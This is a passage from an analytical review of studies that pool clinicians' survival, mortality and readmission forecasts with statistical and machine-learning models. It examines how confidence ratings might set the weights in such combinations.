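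Physicians' errors in SUPPORT partly resembled the formula's. In *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, Zhong and Lynn studied 1,757 SUPPORT patients with advanced cancer, whose survival 484 physicians had forecast. Overall, the physicians' and the formula's average forecasts both almost exactly matched actual survival at two and six months. Within each of three diagnoses, the formula's average was within 3% of actual survival and the physicians' within 9%, and both always erred in the same direction. Some of that agreement is probably chance, since an unlucky run of deaths makes every forecaster look too optimistic. But averaging can't cancel errors in the same direction, so most of SUPPORT's gain from averaging must have come from differences over individual patients. When physicians differed substantially from the formula on a patient, they were as likely to be more pessimistic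 as more optimistic.

In intensive care, a combination also did better than a stronger human forecaster. *Assessing and combining repeated prognosis of physicians and temporal models* (2013) describes models for predicting, on days 2 to 7 of a stay, whether a patient would die in hospital. These models used a severity score from admission and the course of the SOFA score, a daily rating of how severe a patient's organ failure is. The combined models added the average, the maximum and the change in the physicians' predictions, and used logistic regression to set the weights.

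| Forecast | AUC, range over days 2–7 | Brier score, range over days 2–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.78–0.79 | 0.15–0.18 |
| Models without physicians' predictions | 0.71–0.74 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Combined models | 0.80–0.83 | 0.13–0.16 |

The physicians ranked patients clearly better than the models did but had similar Brier scores, which suggests that their probabilities were less well calibrated. Some of the combined model's improvement in Brier score may therefore come from recalibrating the physicians' forecasts. Some of its gain in AUC may come from averaging the physicians' predictions over several days, which is steadier than using one day's, rather than from adding the SOFA scores. A regression on the physicians' predictions alone would have separated these two effects. The paper calls for extensive validation elsewhere.

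For cancer, the results are less clear. Gensheimer, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Automated model versus treating physician for predicting survival time*, trained a machine-learning model on the doctors' notes, laboratory results and vital signs of 14,600 Stanford patients whose cancer had spread. In 2015 and 2016, radiation oncologists estimated the life expectancy of patients they were treating, and the researchers analysed 879 courses of treatment in 685 of these patients. For survival to one year, the AUC was 0.72 for the physicians, 0.77 for the machine-learning model, and 0.68 for a traditional model that used only the patient's general level of functioning. The physicians' confidence interval, 0.63 to 0.81, includes the machine-learning model's 0.77, so the model's lead over them is uncertain.

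The researchers also tested combined predictions, which Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports were the best. It gives figures for how well each separate forecast ranked patients by survival time (0.67 for physicians, 0.70 for the machine-learning model and 0.64 for the traditional model) but none for the combination. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the gain was large enough to matter or larger than chance would produce.

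*Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) reports results for a fixed rule. At City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, 74 oncologists and advanced practice clinicians had to answer the three-month surprise question whenever they ordered a new treatment for a patient whose cancer had spread. Meanwhile, a model ran for 20 months, and its forecasts were not shown to anyone. The study compared 3,099 pairs of forecasts for 2,041 patients, and about 15% of the pairs were for patients who died within three months.

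To make the comparison fair, the researchers set the model's threshold so that it identified the same share of deaths as the oncologists did, about 30%. At that threshold, 60% of the patients the model flagged died within three months, compared with 35% of those the oncologists flagged. Among patients flagged by both, 69% died, but this group included only 12.5% of all the deaths.

Neither rule seems to beat the model alone. The model could have reached about the same 69% with a higher threshold, so that figure doesn't by itself show synergy. A smooth ROC curve with the model's published AUC of 0.81 passes very close to its published result. On that curve, a threshold with as few false alarms as the both-high rule would catch about 14% of deaths, slightly more than the rule did. The published percentages imply that the either-high rule would have caught about 46% of deaths, while the model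 alone, with a lower threshold and the same number of false alarms, would have caught about 54%.

The oncologists' answers may still have contained some information that the model lacked. Among patients the model did not flag, about 26% of those an oncologist flagged died within three months, compared with about 10% of the others. As in the Toronto ward study, however, some of the patients flagged only by an oncologist may simply have had model risks just below the threshold.

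The timing of the question was also bad for candour, since an oncologist who has just ordered a new treatment has some reason not to record that the patient may die within three months. Among patients whose treatment changed, the oncologists changed their answer for 31, while the correct answer changed for 155. The model's advantage was concentrated in encounters close to death. When Zachariah and colleagues excluded encounters in the last 36 days of life, the model's flags and the oncologists' were right about equally often.

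### Readmission

About a fifth of the patients in the two hospital studies below were readmitted within 30 days of discharge. Readmission is harder to predict than death because it depends on illness and also on money, family, housing and follow-up care. Clinicians might be expected to know more about these other factors than the electronic record shows.

Nguyen, Washington and colleagues (2021), in *Man vs. Machine*, tested this at Parkland Hospital in Dallas, a public hospital that serves many uninsured patients. They asked clinicians to rate each patient's risk of readmission on a five-point scale on the day the patient was due to leave. The clinicians did not see the hospital model's forecast, which used 24 items from the patient's record. The study covered 1,183 hospital stays and 106 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors. To catch readmissions elsewhere, the researchers also checked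 claims from 80 hospitals within 100 miles.

The clinicians and the model both had an AUC of 0.66. Logistic regression on the two gave 0.70, significantly better than either. The researchers also divided each set of forecasts into high and low risk:

| Forecast | Share of stays flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged patients readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 26% | 43.9% | 79.0% | 35.4% |
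| Model | 56% | 75.2% | 48.9% | 28.5% |
| Combination | 40% | 65.5% | 66.7% | 34.0% |

(The first column is derived from the other published figures.) The researchers' choice of cut-offs mostly explains why Nguyen and colleagues describe the clinicians as better at recognising who would stay out of hospital and the model as better at recognising who would return. A clinician's rating counted as high risk only at 4 or 5 out of 5, while the model's cut-off came from an earlier group of patients and flagged more than half of the patients in this study. With equal AUCs, a stricter cut-off for the model would have made its results much more like the clinicians'.

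The combination's sensitivity and specificity both lay between those of the clinicians and the model, but it did better than choosing between them at random. A hospital that followed the clinicians for a random 59% of patients and the model for the rest would match the combination's specificity of 66.7%, but its sensitivity would be about 57%, compared with 65.5% for the combination.

Nguyen and colleagues fitted the regression and scored it on the same patients, which inflates its AUC. The regression had at most five weights and the data included 246 readmissions, so by a rough calculation the inflation is just under 0.01. That should not erase a gain of about 0.03, at least in that hospital and that autumn.

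Clinicians' knowledge of patients' social circumstances did not give them the advantage the researchers had expected. For the 296 stays where clinicians named a social problem, mental illness or substance abuse as the most likely reason for readmission, the model did slightly better than the clinicians. The combination still did best for these stays, with an AUC of 0.74.

*Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions* (Miller, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) is a smaller study that is sometimes read as a negative result. The researchers collected percentage forecasts from senior doctors (attendings), residents and nurses for 359 patients leaving an academic hospital, 78 of whom came back within 30 days. They compared these forecasts with the LACE index, a simple score based on length of stay, whether the admission was urgent, other illnesses and recent emergency visits.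 They then used regression to test whether the index still predicted readmission after accounting for the clinician's forecast.

| Clinicians | Forecasts available | AUC of clinicians alone | Change in odds per LACE point, given the clinician's forecast | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendings | 349 | 0.69 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) | 0.089 |
| Residents | 336 | 0.64 | 1.10 (1.02–1.20) | 0.019 |
| Nurses | 242 | 0.63 | 1.10 (0.99–1.22) | 0.067 |

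The index alone had an AUC of 0.62. Its estimated effect is almost identical in all three rows, so the figures don't support Miller and colleagues' conclusion that it added something to the forecasts of inexperienced clinicians but not to those of experienced ones. The nurses' result missed significance, but it rests on 94 fewer forecasts than the residents'. The study is too small to show whether the index helps attendings.

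### A statistical stand-in for the clinician

Both readmission studies needed a new forecast from a clinician for every patient. Researchers working with the Mayo Clinic in Arizona tried to avoid this with a method they call a "centaur", after the chess teams that pair a person with a computer. They used it to predict readmission within 30 days of a kidney, liver or heart transplant. *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, an early version of the paper by Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues, reports that human input raised the algorithm's AUC by 2.46%. A later version, by Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues, explains the method in more detail and gives similar results.

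A standard machine-learning algorithm trained on records of 1,537 transplants reached an AUC of 0.84 on patients held back from training. In a survey conducted afterward, 38 clinicians gave 125 assessments of 83 patients, using the same information as the algorithm. Their forecasts were barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.55.

Next, the researchers fitted a linear formula to predict a clinician's prognosis from six items, including the patient's age, weight for height, average blood sugar and history of diabetes. They applied the formula to all 1,537 patients and retrained the algorithm with the formula's output as an additional input. The algorithm's AUC rose by 0.024 to 0.864, even though the formula alone had an AUC of only 0.57.

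Dean and colleagues attribute the gain to complementary information from human experts. That is hard to accept if "complementary information" has its usual meaning, because every item in the formula was already among the algorithm's inputs, and nobody examined a new patient or asked how she was coping at home. One of the paper's theorems also shows that the benefit depends on the part of the human forecast that a model of the same form as the algorithm couldn't reproduce from the patient's data. A model that can represent straight-line relationships can reproduce a linear formula exactly, so that part is zero.

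Two other explanations are likelier. The algorithm was built from decision trees, which approximate a straight line with a series of steps, so being given a linear summary may have helped when data were scarce. The gain may instead have been luck. Each test group held about a quarter of the patients, and so at most about 90 readmissions, which makes the standard error of an AUC of 0.84 nearly 0.03. The uncertainty in the difference between two forecasts of the same patients is smaller, but it isn't negligible. A simple check would be to give the algorithm a linear formula fitted to patients' actual readmissions instead of to clinicians' answers. If that helped just as much, the clinicians' judgement had contributed nothing.

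The centaur may still be a useful way to improve an algorithm with little extra work. But it builds clinicians' general knowledge into a model, and it can't show what pooling the model's prognosis with a bedside clinician's would add.

### Null results and language models

The study that tested pooling on the most patients found no benefit over the model alone, though its outcome was hospital admission rather than survival or readmission. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025), 574 triage nurses at Mount Sinai answered yes or no to whether each patient would need admission, across 46,912 visits to six departments. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time, the model 86.7%, and a vote combining the two 86.2%.

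Three features of the test made it hard for the nurses to improve on the model's predictions. First, the combination predicted admission only if more than half of the votes favoured it. If the nurse and the model had one vote each, both had to predict admission, so the nurse could overrule the model's predictions of admission but couldn't add any that it had missed. Second, the study measured accuracy as the share of correct predictions, and since the hospitals admitted only about a fifth of these patients, predicting that nobody would be admitted would have scored about 80%. Third, the model's inputs already included the urgency category and the notes that the triage nurse had just entered. The study is good evidence that this vote doesn't help, but weaker evidence that the nurses knew nothing that could have improved the model's predictions.

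Almost no studies seem to have pooled clinicians' prognoses with those of large language models. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, a 2025 study, combined physicians with five language models, and the mixed groups outperformed both physicians and language models alone. But the task was diagnosis from written cases. Two forecasters who separately reach the same diagnosis are probably right, because there are many possible wrong answers. They can much more easily agree by mistake when predicting death or survival, since only one wrong answer is possible.

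Research on prognosis has mostly compared language models with doctors or scores. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which ChatGPT-4 predicted which patients on high-flow oxygen would need a breathing tube within 48 hours. ChatGPT-4's AUC was 0.82, similar to that of specialists and well above the 0.66 of other physicians. *Human Versus Machine in Survival Prediction for Metastatic Spinal Cord Compression* (Sharma, Masarwa and colleagues, 2026) compared oncologists' predictions, a standard score and ChatGPT-assisted predictions for 100 patients in Nottingham.

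*From Clinical Judgment to Large Language Models* is the most useful comparison for pooling because it also measured how closely the forecasts resembled each other. Thirty-five physicians and eight language models forecast emergency visits and unplanned admissions within 30 days from 404 written cases, which GPT-5 had generated from patient records. The physicians had an AUC of 0.65, the best language models 0.74, and a model trained directly on structured records 0.79. The language models' forecasts correlated with the physicians' at 0.51 to 0.65, compared with 0.37 for the records-based model. A language model whose reasoning resembles a doctor's may be easier to trust, but pooling its forecasts with a doctor's is less useful because the two will tend to share mistakes.

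### The results compared

The table shows AUCs except where it says otherwise. The gain is over the better member.

| Study | Forecast | Clinicians | Model | Combined | Gain | Rule and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knaus and colleagues | Survival to 180 days; 4,028 patients | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.04 | Physicians' estimates added to a formula that was tested on new patients; five hospitals |
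| *Assessing and combining repeated prognosis of physicians and temporal models* | Death in hospital, from intensive care days 2–7 | 0.78–0.79 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.01–0.05 | Regression; still needed outside validation |
| Gensheimer and colleagues | Survival to one year; 685 patients | 0.72 | 0.77 | Best, but no figure | Unknown | Pooled predictions; one centre |
| Zachariah and colleagues | Death within three months; 3,099 forecasts | 0.60 (yes/no) | 0.81 | 0.56 (yes/no) | None apparent | Both-high rule; one cancer centre |
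| Nguyen and colleagues | Readmission; 1,183 stays | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 | Regression, scored on the same patients; one hospital |
| Miller and colleagues | Readmission; 359 patients | 0.63–0.69 | 0.62 | No AUC | Unclear | Regression on the same patients; one hospital |
| Dean and colleagues | Readmission after transplant; 1,537 patients | 0.57 (formula) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.02 | Formula as an extra input, tested on held-out patients; one hospital |
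| Nover and colleagues | Hospital admission; 46,912 visits | 81.6% correct | 86.7% correct | 86.2% correct | −0.5 points | Vote, tested on later patients; six departments |

When pooling helped, it raised AUC by a few hundredths, as it did in the surgical studies. The gains were clearest in SUPPORT and in Dallas, where the clinicians and the model were equally accurate. At City of Hope and Mount Sinai, the models were much more accurate than the clinicians, and pooling by fixed rules added nothing.

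Some arithmetic shows that one should expect this. Suppose clinicians' and models' forecasts both follow bell curves among the patients who have the outcome and among those who don't, and the hospital knows the best weights for combining them. The gain from combining them then depends on the two AUCs and on the correlation between the forecasts among patients with the same outcome.

| Separate AUCs | Gain if correlation is 0 | Gain if it is 0.4 | Gain if it is 0.6 |
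|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 and 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.66 and 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.81 and 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 |

SUPPORT's gain of 0.04 is consistent with a correlation of about 0.4. The last row of the table roughly matches the City of Hope study. The oncologists there had an AUC of only 0.60, but they gave yes-or-no answers. With the same skill, they would have had an AUC of about 0.70 if they had given probabilities. Even then, and with ideal weights, they would probably have added very little to the model, which had an AUC of 0.81. The same calculation for the 404 written cases suggests that the physicians would have added less than 0.01 to the AUC of either kind of model.

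### How much of the gain is likely to last

Testing a rule on the same patients used to fit its weights is probably the least serious problem, because these rules have so few weights. Reliance on single hospitals matters more. A fitted rule depends on how accurate the local clinicians are, how they use the rating scale and what the local model leaves out, and all three differ between hospitals. A hospital that used the Dallas regression, for example, would be assuming that its doctors mean the same thing by "4 out of 5" as the doctors in Dallas. SUPPORT covered five hospitals, but all were academic centres in one country. None of the readmission studies reports testing the same weights in a second hospital.

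Selective publication is harder to measure. A researcher who has both forecasts for the same patients can quickly fit a combination and may report it only if it works. Positive results also appear with little detail, as with the Stanford combination. Flaks-Manov (2021) similarly reports a benefit from adding clinicians' assessments, especially nurses', to the PREADM readmission model.

Several studies comparing clinicians with models have already collected the data needed to test pooling. In *Mortality Prediction in Hip Fracture Patients*, physicians had an AUC of 0.79 for death within 30 days, and two scores had AUCs of 0.77 and 0.73. Pooling ought to help when performance is this close. In *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, a model had an AUC of 0.85 in 100 patients with sepsis and physicians had 0.74, so pooling would probably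 add less. If researchers reanalysed such data and reported the results whether or not pooling helped, the average gain would be much easier to estimate.

The age of the models is the strongest reason to expect less from combining today. SUPPORT's formula used about 16 inputs and LACE uses four, while the City of Hope model used 493 and the Mount Sinai model also used triage notes. Newer models are often more accurate than the clinicians they are compared with, and they use more of what clinicians have already written and ordered. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues' billing-based models had an AUC of 0.71 for readmission, about the same as the Dallas doctors and their model combined, although the patients were different.

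A better model leaves less room for a clinician to improve on it, but the clinician may still have something to add. Most recent tests limited what clinicians could contribute by collecting only yes-or-no answers, using a crude vote, or providing only a written case. Since 2025, no study appears to have pooled a strong current model's survival forecasts with probabilities from clinicians who had examined their patients, and tested the result on new patients.

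## When stated certainty should set the weight

Most rules tested so far give a clinician's forecast the same weight for every patient. But a doctor who has looked after a patient for a week knows more about her than one who met her an hour ago. If clinicians are more accurate when they feel sure, a hospital could give their forecasts more weight in those cases and rely more on the model in the rest.

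### Sure of the outcome or sure of the probability

Suppose two doctors put a woman's risk at 40% while she is on a surgical ward, and a model puts it at 10%. The first doctor has examined her twice and has treated many patients like her. The second is covering the ward for the night and has read only her diagnosis. The first doctor is surer of the 40%, so the model's forecast should change the second doctor's forecast more.

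Treating each forecast as worth a certain number of similar patients shows how much more weight a more certain doctor should get. If the first doctor's knowledge is worth 100 patients, 40 of whom deteriorated, and the model's is worth 50 others, 5 of whom deteriorated, the total is 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the doctor has two thirds of the weight. If the second doctor's knowledge is worth only 10 patients, 4 of whom deteriorated, the total is 9 out of 60, or 15%, and the doctor has one sixth of the weight.

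A doctor's confidence in an estimate is different from how extreme the estimate is. A doctor who gives a risk of 97% is sure what will happen, while one who gives 50% is unsure of the outcome but may be quite sure that the chances are even.

A doctor's probability is easy to confuse with a separate rating of certainty. A doctor who says "she will die, and I'm 90% sure" has given a probability of 90%. If the hospital enters the 90% into its combining rule and then doubles its weight because the doctor was sure, it counts the same evidence twice. Doubling the weight raises the log-odds from 2.20 to 4.39, which raises the risk from 90% to 99%. Log-odds pooling and logistic regression already give extreme forecasts more influence, so a separate certainty rating is useful only if it adds information that the probability doesn't contain.

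### Confident predictions in intensive care

The clearest evidence that certainty matters in prognosis comes from five intensive care units in Philadelphia. In 2013 and 2014, researchers there asked 47 physicians and 128 nurses about 303 patients who had needed a ventilator or drugs to support their circulation. Between the third and sixth day in intensive care, each patient's physician and nurse answered six yes-or-no questions about the patient's future, including whether he or she would be alive in six months. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as confident. Of the 299 patients followed up, 130 died within six months.

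The study's main measure was the **likelihood ratio**. For a prediction of death, this is the share of deaths that physicians predicted, divided by the share of survivors they predicted would die. A ratio of 1 means the prediction carries no information. The counts below are derived from the published ratios, with the last row found by subtraction.

| Physicians' six-month predictions | Deaths correctly predicted | Survivors wrongly predicted to die | Likelihood ratio (95% CI) |
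|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81 of 128 | 18 of 168 | 5.91 (3.74–9.32) |
| Confident | 33 of 40 | 2 of 80 | 33.0 (8.34–130.63) |
| Not confident | 48 of 88 | 16 of 88 | about 3 |

The ratio of 33.0 is very high, but it depends on just two wrong predictions. With one more, it would have been 22.

How much confidence mattered varied with the outcome:

| Outcome | Physicians' AUC when confident | AUC when not confident | p |
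|---|---|---|---|
| Death within six months | 0.90 | 0.70 | <0.001 |
| Not back at original home by six months | 0.81 | 0.62 | <0.001 |
| Unable to use the toilet alone | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.004 |
| Unable to climb ten stairs alone | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Impaired thinking or memory | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

For death in hospital, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that confidence is useless. Only 19 of the 158 patients with confident predictions died in hospital, and the AUC of 0.68 has a confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.80.

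The researchers also built a model from objective variables, including a standard severity score and the patient's other illnesses. Adding the physicians' and nurses' predictions and confidence ratings significantly improved its AUC for death in hospital, death within six months and return home (p < 0.01 for each). The clinicians therefore knew something those variables didn't capture. But the researchers added the predictions and ratings together, so the result doesn't show what the ratings added on their own.

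The yes-or-no format is another reason for caution. A doctor who puts the risk at 95% will answer "will die" more confidently than one who puts it at 55%, so the confidence ratings may have only restored information that the format left out. If the clinicians had given probabilities, as they did for Stone and colleagues, the ratings might have added little. The Philadelphia researchers suggest asking for probabilities in future studies.

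### Updating a model's risk with a likelihood ratio

A hospital can use a likelihood ratio to combine a clinician's prediction with a model's risk estimate. It converts the risk to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio and converts the result back to a risk. For example, a 30% risk of death is odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. If the physician predicts death, the ratio is 5.91, which raises the odds to 2.53 and the risk to 72%. If the physician is also confident in that prediction, the ratio is 33.0 instead, which raises the odds to 14.1 and the risk to 93%.

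| Physician's answer | Likelihood ratio | A model risk of 30% becomes | Range from the ratio's 95% CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will die, confident | 33.0 | 93% | 78–98% |
| Will die, confidence not recorded | 5.91 | 72% | 62–80% |
| Will survive, confidence not recorded | 0.41 | 15% | 12–18% |
| Will survive, confident | 0.18 | 7% | 4–13% |

This calculation assumes that the physician's answer is separate evidence from the model's forecast. More exactly, among patients with the same outcome, the physician must be no more likely to predict death for those the model rates as high risk than for those it rates as low risk. This is rarely true, because physicians and models use many of the same facts. If low blood pressure and failing kidneys raised the model's estimate to 30% and also led the physician to predict death, multiplying by the full ratio counts those findings twice.

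If the model's forecast already includes half of the physician's evidence, measured in log-odds, the right multiplier for the odds is the square root of the likelihood ratio. A confident prediction of death then raises the risk from 30% to 71%, instead of the 93% that the full ratio would give, and a prediction with no confidence recorded raises it to 51% instead of 72%. If the forecast already includes all of the physician's evidence, the risk should stay at 30%.

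In Philadelphia, the physicians' predictions seem to have overlapped only modestly with the severity score. Their likelihood ratios for six-month survival were similar in all four quarters of the severity range, so the physicians were not just repeating the score. A modern model that uses the whole record would probably overlap more with what physicians know.

Even with no overlap, 93% is slightly too high. The ratio of 33.0 compares patients within the confident group, but physicians were confident about 48% of the patients who survived and only 31% of those who died. Confidence alone, apart from the prediction, was therefore a mildly good sign. Counting both the confidence and the prediction gives a ratio of about 22 and a risk of 90%.

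The wide interval matters more for some decisions than for others. At either 78% or 98%, the palliative care team should meet the patient. But a family deciding whether to continue life support would want to know whether 22 in 100 such patients survive or only 2. The true ratio could also be lower than the interval suggests if some predictions of death were self-fulfilling. The researchers think this had little effect on their results, since physicians predicted only 29 of the 69 in-hospital deaths. Self-fulfilling predictions could still have affected a ratio that depends on so few errors.

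### Weighting each answer by its confidence

Instead of multiplying by a published ratio, a hospital can estimate from its own past cases how much a confident answer is worth. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, describe a method that works as follows when there are two possible answers:

1. The person and the machine each choose an answer and give a confidence.
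2. Each confidence gets a plus sign if the choice was the first answer and a minus sign if it was the second. Call the results x_H for the human and x_M for the machine.
3. Logistic regression on past cases estimates a weight for each forecaster: log-odds(p) = b₀ + b₁x_H + b₂x_M.
4. In a new case, the formula gives the probability of the first answer, and the team chooses that answer if the probability is above 50%.

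Suppose the first answer is "will die", b₀ is 0, and the weights are 2 for the doctor and 3 for the model. The doctor predicts death with a confidence of 0.8, and the model predicts survival with a confidence of 0.4. The log-odds of death are (2 × 0.8) − (3 × 0.4) = 0.4, which is a 60% risk. If the doctor's confidence were 0.3, the risk would be 35%.

When forecasters give probabilities, the sign of the log-odds shows which outcome they consider more likely, and the size shows by how much. An ordinary regression on the clinicians' and models' log-odds therefore already weights each forecast by confidence in this sense.

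Yáñez and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, neither of them medical. In the first, 145 people and five image classifiers sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as "dog" or "oven". At the highest level of distortion, most classifiers were more accurate than the people, yet adding a person to a team of one or two classifiers always improved it. The gain did not depend on confidence, since the teams with a person did equally well when the researchers gave every answer the same confidence (p = 0.77).

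The second task, BrainBench, is to identify which of two summaries of a neuroscience study gives the real results. The researchers used 503 answers from 171 neuroscientists and three language models from the Llama 2 family. Each model chose the summary whose wording it could predict better, and its confidence was the size of the difference in predictability. The models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, but adding a neuroscientist improved every team of models. Confidence mattered here, because without it teams with a neuroscientist no longer reliably beat teams of models alone (p = 0.36).

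In an earlier version of the paper (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024), the neuroscientists were right 63.2% of the time at low confidence, 66.5% at medium and 81.9% at high. In log-odds, a high-confidence answer was worth 2.8 times as much as a low-confidence one, but a medium-confidence answer only 1.3 times as much. A hospital that scored the levels 1, 2 and 3 would give the middle one too much weight, so it should estimate a separate value for each level if it has enough data.

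Yáñez and colleagues give two conditions for a team to beat both of its members. Each member must be right more often when surer, and the members must make mistakes on different cases. They call the first condition calibration, but it is weaker than calibration in the usual sense. A doctor who is right 60% of the time when claiming to be 80% sure, and 75% of the time when claiming to be 95% sure, is badly calibrated, but she still meets the condition, and regression can correct her exaggeration. If she were right 70% of the time at both levels, no correction would make her confidence informative. The researchers add a setting for such forecasters that shrinks every confidence towards the same value, but it made no difference on either task.

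The researchers deliberately chose language models that were not the best at BrainBench, because a person can add little to a far superior model. Their significance tests assume that teams sharing members and cases are independent, so the p-values probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

### Bayesian combination

The regression simplifies an earlier method from *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022). That model assumes that the person and the machine each have a score for every possible answer, and that the correct answer tends to score higher. Only the machine's scores are visible, so the model infers the person's scores from their choice and their confidence rating (low, medium or high). It also estimates each forecaster's accuracy and the correlation between their scores, then calculates which answer is most probable.

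Estimating the correlation has an advantage over multiplying by a likelihood ratio, which assumes the correlation is zero. For this study's distorted pictures, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine and about 0.7 between two people or two machines. This is why a person could improve a team of machines that were better than the person.

In Steyvers and colleagues' full model, people's confidence ratings raised accuracy slightly, from 92.8% to 93.3% for the least distorted pictures and from 73.8% to 74.8% for the most distorted. The machines' confidence added more, 2.2 and 4.7 percentage points. Yáñez and colleagues found no benefit from confidence with the same pictures, possibly because they entered the machines' scores as raw probabilities. Most scores were near the top of the scale, where 0.95 and 0.999 look almost the same. The Bayesian model used log-odds, which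 separate them.

On BrainBench, the regression was more accurate than the Bayesian model (p < 0.01) and ran in seconds, while the Bayesian model took 12 to 13 days. The two methods did equally well for teams of one person and one machine sorting the least distorted pictures. Yáñez and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian model lost information on BrainBench because it required cutting the neuroscientists' slider ratings into three levels. The regression seems the better choice for a hospital combining one doctor's forecast with one model's, because it is easier to check and refit.

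### Following the more confident forecaster

An even simpler rule is to adopt the forecast of whoever is more confident. *Does interaction matter?* cites an earlier study which found that this rule could make a pair more accurate than either member. The rule requires no discussion, so it avoids the biases that discussion can bring.

With two forecasters of equal weight, the rule of taking the more confident forecast always picks the same answer as the confidence-weighted regression, because the log-odds further from zero set the sign of the sum when the two disagree. The probabilities differ, however. If the doctor gives an 80% risk of death and the model 30%, the rule gives 80%, because the doctor's forecast is further from 50%. Adding the log-odds gives 63%, because the model's forecast counts as evidence against death.

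The rule has two further problems in prognosis. A doctor's "4 out of 5" and a model's 0.9 are on different scales, so it may be unclear who is more confident. And for a rare outcome, distance from 50% is the wrong measure of confidence. On a ward where 1% of patients deteriorate, the model will give most patients a risk near 1%, which is far from 50%. If a doctor puts one of them at 40%, the rule selects the model's estimate and the doctor's warning has no effect.

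*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a better version that compares expected accuracy instead of raw confidence. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of patients, and the model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.85. The hospital should follow the model when the model's confidence is above 0.85 and the doctor when it is below. If the model is more accurate than the doctor even at its lowest confidence, the hospital should always follow the model. This simple form assumes the doctor is equally sure about every patient.

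In medicine, the evidence on following the most confident person comes from groups of doctors making diagnoses. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) simulated groups of three to nine GPs by combining diagnoses the GPs had made separately. In one dataset, 260 GPs had diagnosed nine written cases; in the other, 30 GPs had seen actors playing patients. Choosing the most confident GP's diagnosis helped slightly with the written cases and not at all with the actors, and choosing the most common diagnosis worked better in both. Confidence tracked accuracy for the written cases but not for the consultations with actors, which were closer to real practice.

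A study of more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, found that following the most confident doctor in each case beat relying on the group's best doctor only if the doctors were about equally accurate. When their accuracy differed more, a confident but weaker doctor overruled the best one too often.

In *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) propose a model of when confidence misleads, in which an expert samples several signs from a case and becomes more confident the more of them point the same way. Confident experts would therefore be right more often when most signs point to the right answer, but wrong more often in the minority of cases where most signs point to the wrong one. In data from 102 radiologists reading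 mammograms and 13 physicians reading spine images, experts were less confident about cases that divided their colleagues, as the model predicted, whether or not the majority was right.

A patient who is bleeding internally but has normal vital signs could be a misleading case of this kind. The doctor and the model may both be confident that she is safe, and no weighting by confidence would reveal the mistake.

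### Overconfidence and unused ratings

The Philadelphia result is encouraging, but a study of cancer outpatients in South Korea found no link between certainty and accuracy. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022) asked eight oncologists how many weeks each of 200 patients would live and how confident they were, from 0% to 100%. A forecast counted as accurate if it was within a third of the patient's actual survival. Forecasts made with 40–60% confidence were accurate 35.1% of the time, compared with 31.4% for those made with 70–100% confidence. The correlation between forecast and actual survival was also almost the same at both levels (0.60 and 0.62).

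The two studies may differ because their clinicians answered different questions. In Philadelphia, clinicians rated their confidence in a yes-or-no answer, which largely reflects how extreme their probability is. The oncologists rated their confidence in an estimate in weeks, which is closer to certainty about the forecast itself. A hospital whose clinicians already gave probabilities would need this second kind of certainty, and the small oncology study found no sign that it was informative. But the eight oncologists worked at one hospital and most had over ten years' experience, so the result may not hold for a mix of trainees and consultants.

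The oncologists also seem to have avoided low ratings, since the published percentages fit 114 forecasts at 40–60%, 86 at 70–100% and none below 40%. The GPs in Blanchard and colleagues' study rarely used low ratings either. In *Specialist palliative medicine physicians and nurses accuracy at predicting imminent death*, staff could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether a patient would die within 72 hours. Doctors chose "unsure" in 3 of 46 predictions and nurses in 5 of 37. A hospital can't estimate a weight for "unsure" from three predictions. It should merge levels that clinicians rarely use, or ask them to compare patients ("which five of today's forecasts are you least sure of?"), which forces them to use the whole scale.

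Overconfidence is easier to correct if it is consistent. *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients* reports that when intensive care doctors and nurses put the chance of survival between 0% and 60%, actual survival was about 20 percentage points higher. A forecast of 10% thus corresponded to actual survival of about 30%. In log-odds, these are −2.20 and −0.85, so the forecast was more than twice as certain as the outcomes supported. The bias was similar across professions and hospitals, so a single recalibration could remove much of it.

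Clinicians should also rate their certainty separately. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* notes that the confidence ratings of two people who repeatedly make decisions together tend to converge. Once a doctor's and a nurse's ratings have converged, they no longer indicate which of the two knows more.

### Language models' stated confidence

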